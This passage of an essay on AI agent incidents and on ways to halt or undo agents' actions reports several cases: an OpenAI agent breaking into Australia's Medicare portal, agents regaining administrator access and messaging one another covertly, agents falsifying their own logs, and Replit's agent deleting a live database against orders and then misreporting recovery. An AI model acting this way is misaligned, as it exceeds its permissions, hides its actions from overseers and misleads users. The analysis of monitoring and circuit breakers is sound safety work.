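The second case involved one agent and far less activity. OpenAI had given the agent a research task about medical spending. On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

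Documents released to the Australian parliament give most of the later dates, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- Staff read the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.
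- On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
- The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the intrusion and another four to report it. The Australian agency took five days to confirm the weakness, which was slower than a market halt but faster than the detection and reporting that came before.

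OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look back, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

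That admission matters more than the delay. The only people who had a record of the agent's actions and were checking for problems worked for its developer, much as Cruise held the best video of its robotaxi accident. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, but outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI for that finding.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring training runs in real time, and an alarm is raised if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. At the same hearing, Anthropic, a rival developer, said it had searched hundreds of millions of records of its own agents' work and found no similar breach in Australia.

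Disclosure was voluntary in all these cases. After agents took over part of a German wiki, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents (Fortune (2026)). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, and wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

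In November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law, planned for 2027, that would make reporting AI breaches compulsory and create a regulator able to impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The official review was more cautious, and its third recommendation was that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

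### Who can halt an agent?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it without anyone else's consent. OpenAI did this in July, but it took more than a week to reach every copy, whereas the CME had only one matching system to pause. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped training or running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more version that they had missed.

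Stopping agents also leaves behind whatever they have stored. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access without the agents that had first obtained it. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

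An organisation under attack can also stop an agent inside its own systems without knowing who runs it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weakness, cancelled the stolen access keys and rebuilt the affected machines while the attacker was still unidentified. The agent can still move to another organisation's systems, just as trading can move to another exchange when only one halts. The agent in Australia, for example, turned to the Medicare portal after it failed at one health agency.

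Neither kind of stop works on a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot switch it off. Breeden, in the Bank of England speech that also discussed the CrowdStrike failure, said such models were only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones and noted that people can break their safeguards.

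Hugging Face's investigation shows why some people want models that no company can switch off. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and they first tried models from commercial providers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines and finished in hours what they thought would usually take days.

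No body can halt agents across all developers, cloud companies and private machines. Australia's planned regulator could punish a company that does business in Australia, but it could not stop someone in another country from running a copied model. The SEC could make every US share-trading venue obey the same pause because the venues need its permission to operate, whereas people do not need a licence to run an AI agent.

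### What people can undo

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered his data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

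Lemkin recovered his data because a copy existed outside the agent's control. What the agent told him about what he could restore was wrong, and he might have given up if he had believed it.

Restoring a backup undoes an agent's changes to stored data, but most of what an agent does in other organisations' systems needs a different remedy.

| What an agent did | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
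| Deleted or altered data | Restore a backup | Gaps where people made changes after the backup |
| Took access keys | Cancel them and issue new ones | Whatever it did with them beforehand |
| Copied private data | Delete the known copies | Copies that nobody knows about |
| Sent a message | Send a correction | Decisions people made after reading it |
| Paid by card | Dispute the payment | A loss for a seller who has already delivered |
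| Sent money by instant transfer | Ask for it back | The whole loss, if the recipient refuses |

Hugging Face faced several of these at once. It could replace its keys and machines, but agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent had copied rows from a private data set into a public one. Removing the public data set stops new readers but does not delete any copies people had already downloaded.

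One action did less harm because of a built-in delay. On 13 July, agents altered a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, which happens only if somebody accepts the proposal. The proposal was closed before anyone accepted it, so the altered code never reached a release. The delay had much the same effect as the days between a trade and its settlement.

Software engineers have long arranged work so that they can back out of it. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long task split into steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

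An agent organising a conference might reserve a room, which it can release free of charge for 24 hours, order food, which it can cancel until Friday, and email 300 guests. If the caterer turns out to be closed that day, the agent can release the room and start again, as long as it has not sent the emails. It should therefore send them last. Holding them for half an hour would also let somebody who spotted a wrong date after ten minutes stop all 300.

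Researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM built STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. STRATUS makes its changes in groups. If a group leaves the system in worse condition than before, STRATUS undoes the whole group and tries another repair. On two sets of test problems, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents.

An AI agent's actions look easier to undo on a company's own computers. Engineers can judge a cloud system by counting alerts and failed requests, and one organisation controls everything that needs changing back. But a shop that has shipped goods to an agent's customer has no duty to accept an undo command from the agent's software.

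*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes tools for voiding or undoing an agent's actions, along with ways to identify agents and report incidents. It treats rollbacks as something organisations would have to build together. Payments are a natural place to start, because banks and card companies already have procedures for reversing some fraudulent ones.

With shared rollbacks, a buyer could keep a concert ticket that rose in price and blame the agent for one that fell. Nasdaq faced the same problem with traders who reported typing errors. Exchanges avoid it by looking at the price, but most purchases have no reference price that both sides accept, so someone would have to decide what the buyer had authorised. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability for mistaken transactions among the questions that agent payments leave open.

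A rollback also needs a trustworthy record of what happened. METR found that agents in the July tests had researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained successful falsifications, though all those it saw were small. There were more than a thousand extremely long logs, so METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. An exchange has an easier job because it records each trade itself and traders cannot edit the record.

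### Proposals for circuit breakers

The most detailed plan comes from five researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a future in which large numbers of specialised agents hire one another and together do things that none could do alone. They want this trade to take place in a controlled market, separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. The circuit breaker would work in stages:

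1. Monitoring software watches for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.
2. If a sign passes its limit, the market raises the cost of transactions or limits how often particular agents can act.
3. In a serious case, it pauses all non-essential activity.
4. People or systems analyse the cause, and full operation resumes only after they have classified the problem and contained it if necessary.

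The fourth step addresses what went wrong at OpenAI on 7 July, when staff restarted tests before anyone had put the evidence together. The second step slows one agent, whereas a market halt stops everybody trading a share. Slowing one agent has little effect on the others, so operators could do it on weaker evidence.

The plan also needs a way to find all the work an agent has delegated. If one agent delegates to five others and each of those delegates to four more, 26 agents are working. Stopping the first leaves 25 running, and some may have no instruction to stop when the agent that delegated to them does. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track every delegated task and give every agent a registered identity tied to a legal owner. Agents taking on high-stakes work would put up a deposit and lose it if an overseer found they had acted maliciously or negligently.

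*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains why separation matters to them. It classifies agent economies partly by permeability, meaning how easily effects pass between them and the human economy. A crash among agents that trade only credits for computing time might not spread beyond those agents. If the agents can also spend their owners' money, the owners' suppliers and banks are exposed too.

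July's events are a reason not to rely on that separation. OpenAI had also put its agents in closed environments and let them fetch software only through an internal store, but agents used the store to post messages to one another and to reach the internet. Tomašev and colleagues foresaw this difficulty, which they call the leakage problem. An agent market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and problems can spread through any channel that lets it do so. Their plan therefore adds further layers of protection, including human checks before consequential actions, though they doubt that people could keep up with a very large number of requests.

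In June 2026 Breeden said that the Bank of England needed to explore whether AI trading requires guardrails like circuit breakers, or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. She did not propose a design. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly, and that agents that react alike to the same trigger could make price swings worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design choices make agents herd.

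The Bank's version is more likely to work soon, because traded assets already have prices, venues and regulators. Wang and Saxena simulated a freeze of this kind on trading agents, and it limited the fall after a fake headline.

### Choosing when to stop

Nobody has agreed on what should trigger a halt for agents outside finance. A limit on messages between agents could have caught the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since the board had more than a thousand messages within hours. But it would have missed that year's Medicare intrusion, in which one agent collected data from one website. A limit low enough to catch that intrusion would also stop a lot of ordinary research.

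Normal work can look alarming too. A payroll agent might make 20,000 payments on the last Friday of the month and almost none on other days, while a theft might take only one payment. An operator could set a separate limit for each job, but they would have to know each job well, and the limits would not be comparable between companies.

OpenAI's new alarm goes off when a system exceeds its permissions, rather than when a quantity passes a limit. If a test should have no internet access, any connection is a breach. This is the most promising kind of trigger for agents because it needs no common measure of harm. But it works only if someone has set the right permissions and the alarm leads to a stop. It also does not help when an agent does damage using access it is supposed to have, as Replit's did.

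A second objection is that stopping agents can itself do harm. OpenAI could close its tests with little harm, but pausing a model that thousands of businesses use would also stop agents that handle hospital bookings, answer customers or pay suppliers, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Suppose an agent has paid 250 of a company's 400 invoices when somebody uses a kill switch. Suppliers owed on the other 150 have to wait, and some may be unable to pay their own staff. If the agent then restarts from the top of its list, it pays the first 250 twice.

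Engineers can prevent the double payment by giving each invoice a unique number and having the bank reject repeats. The waiting is harder to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause, but somebody would have to decide in advance what is essential, and a faulty agent doing exempt work would keep running.

These objections are strong against a single switch for all agents. They are weaker against stopping one agent, cancelling its access keys or holding its payments for an hour, which organisations can already do without waiting for an agreement. Hugging Face's repairs were also local, and it could make them without a common trigger or knowing who the attacker was.
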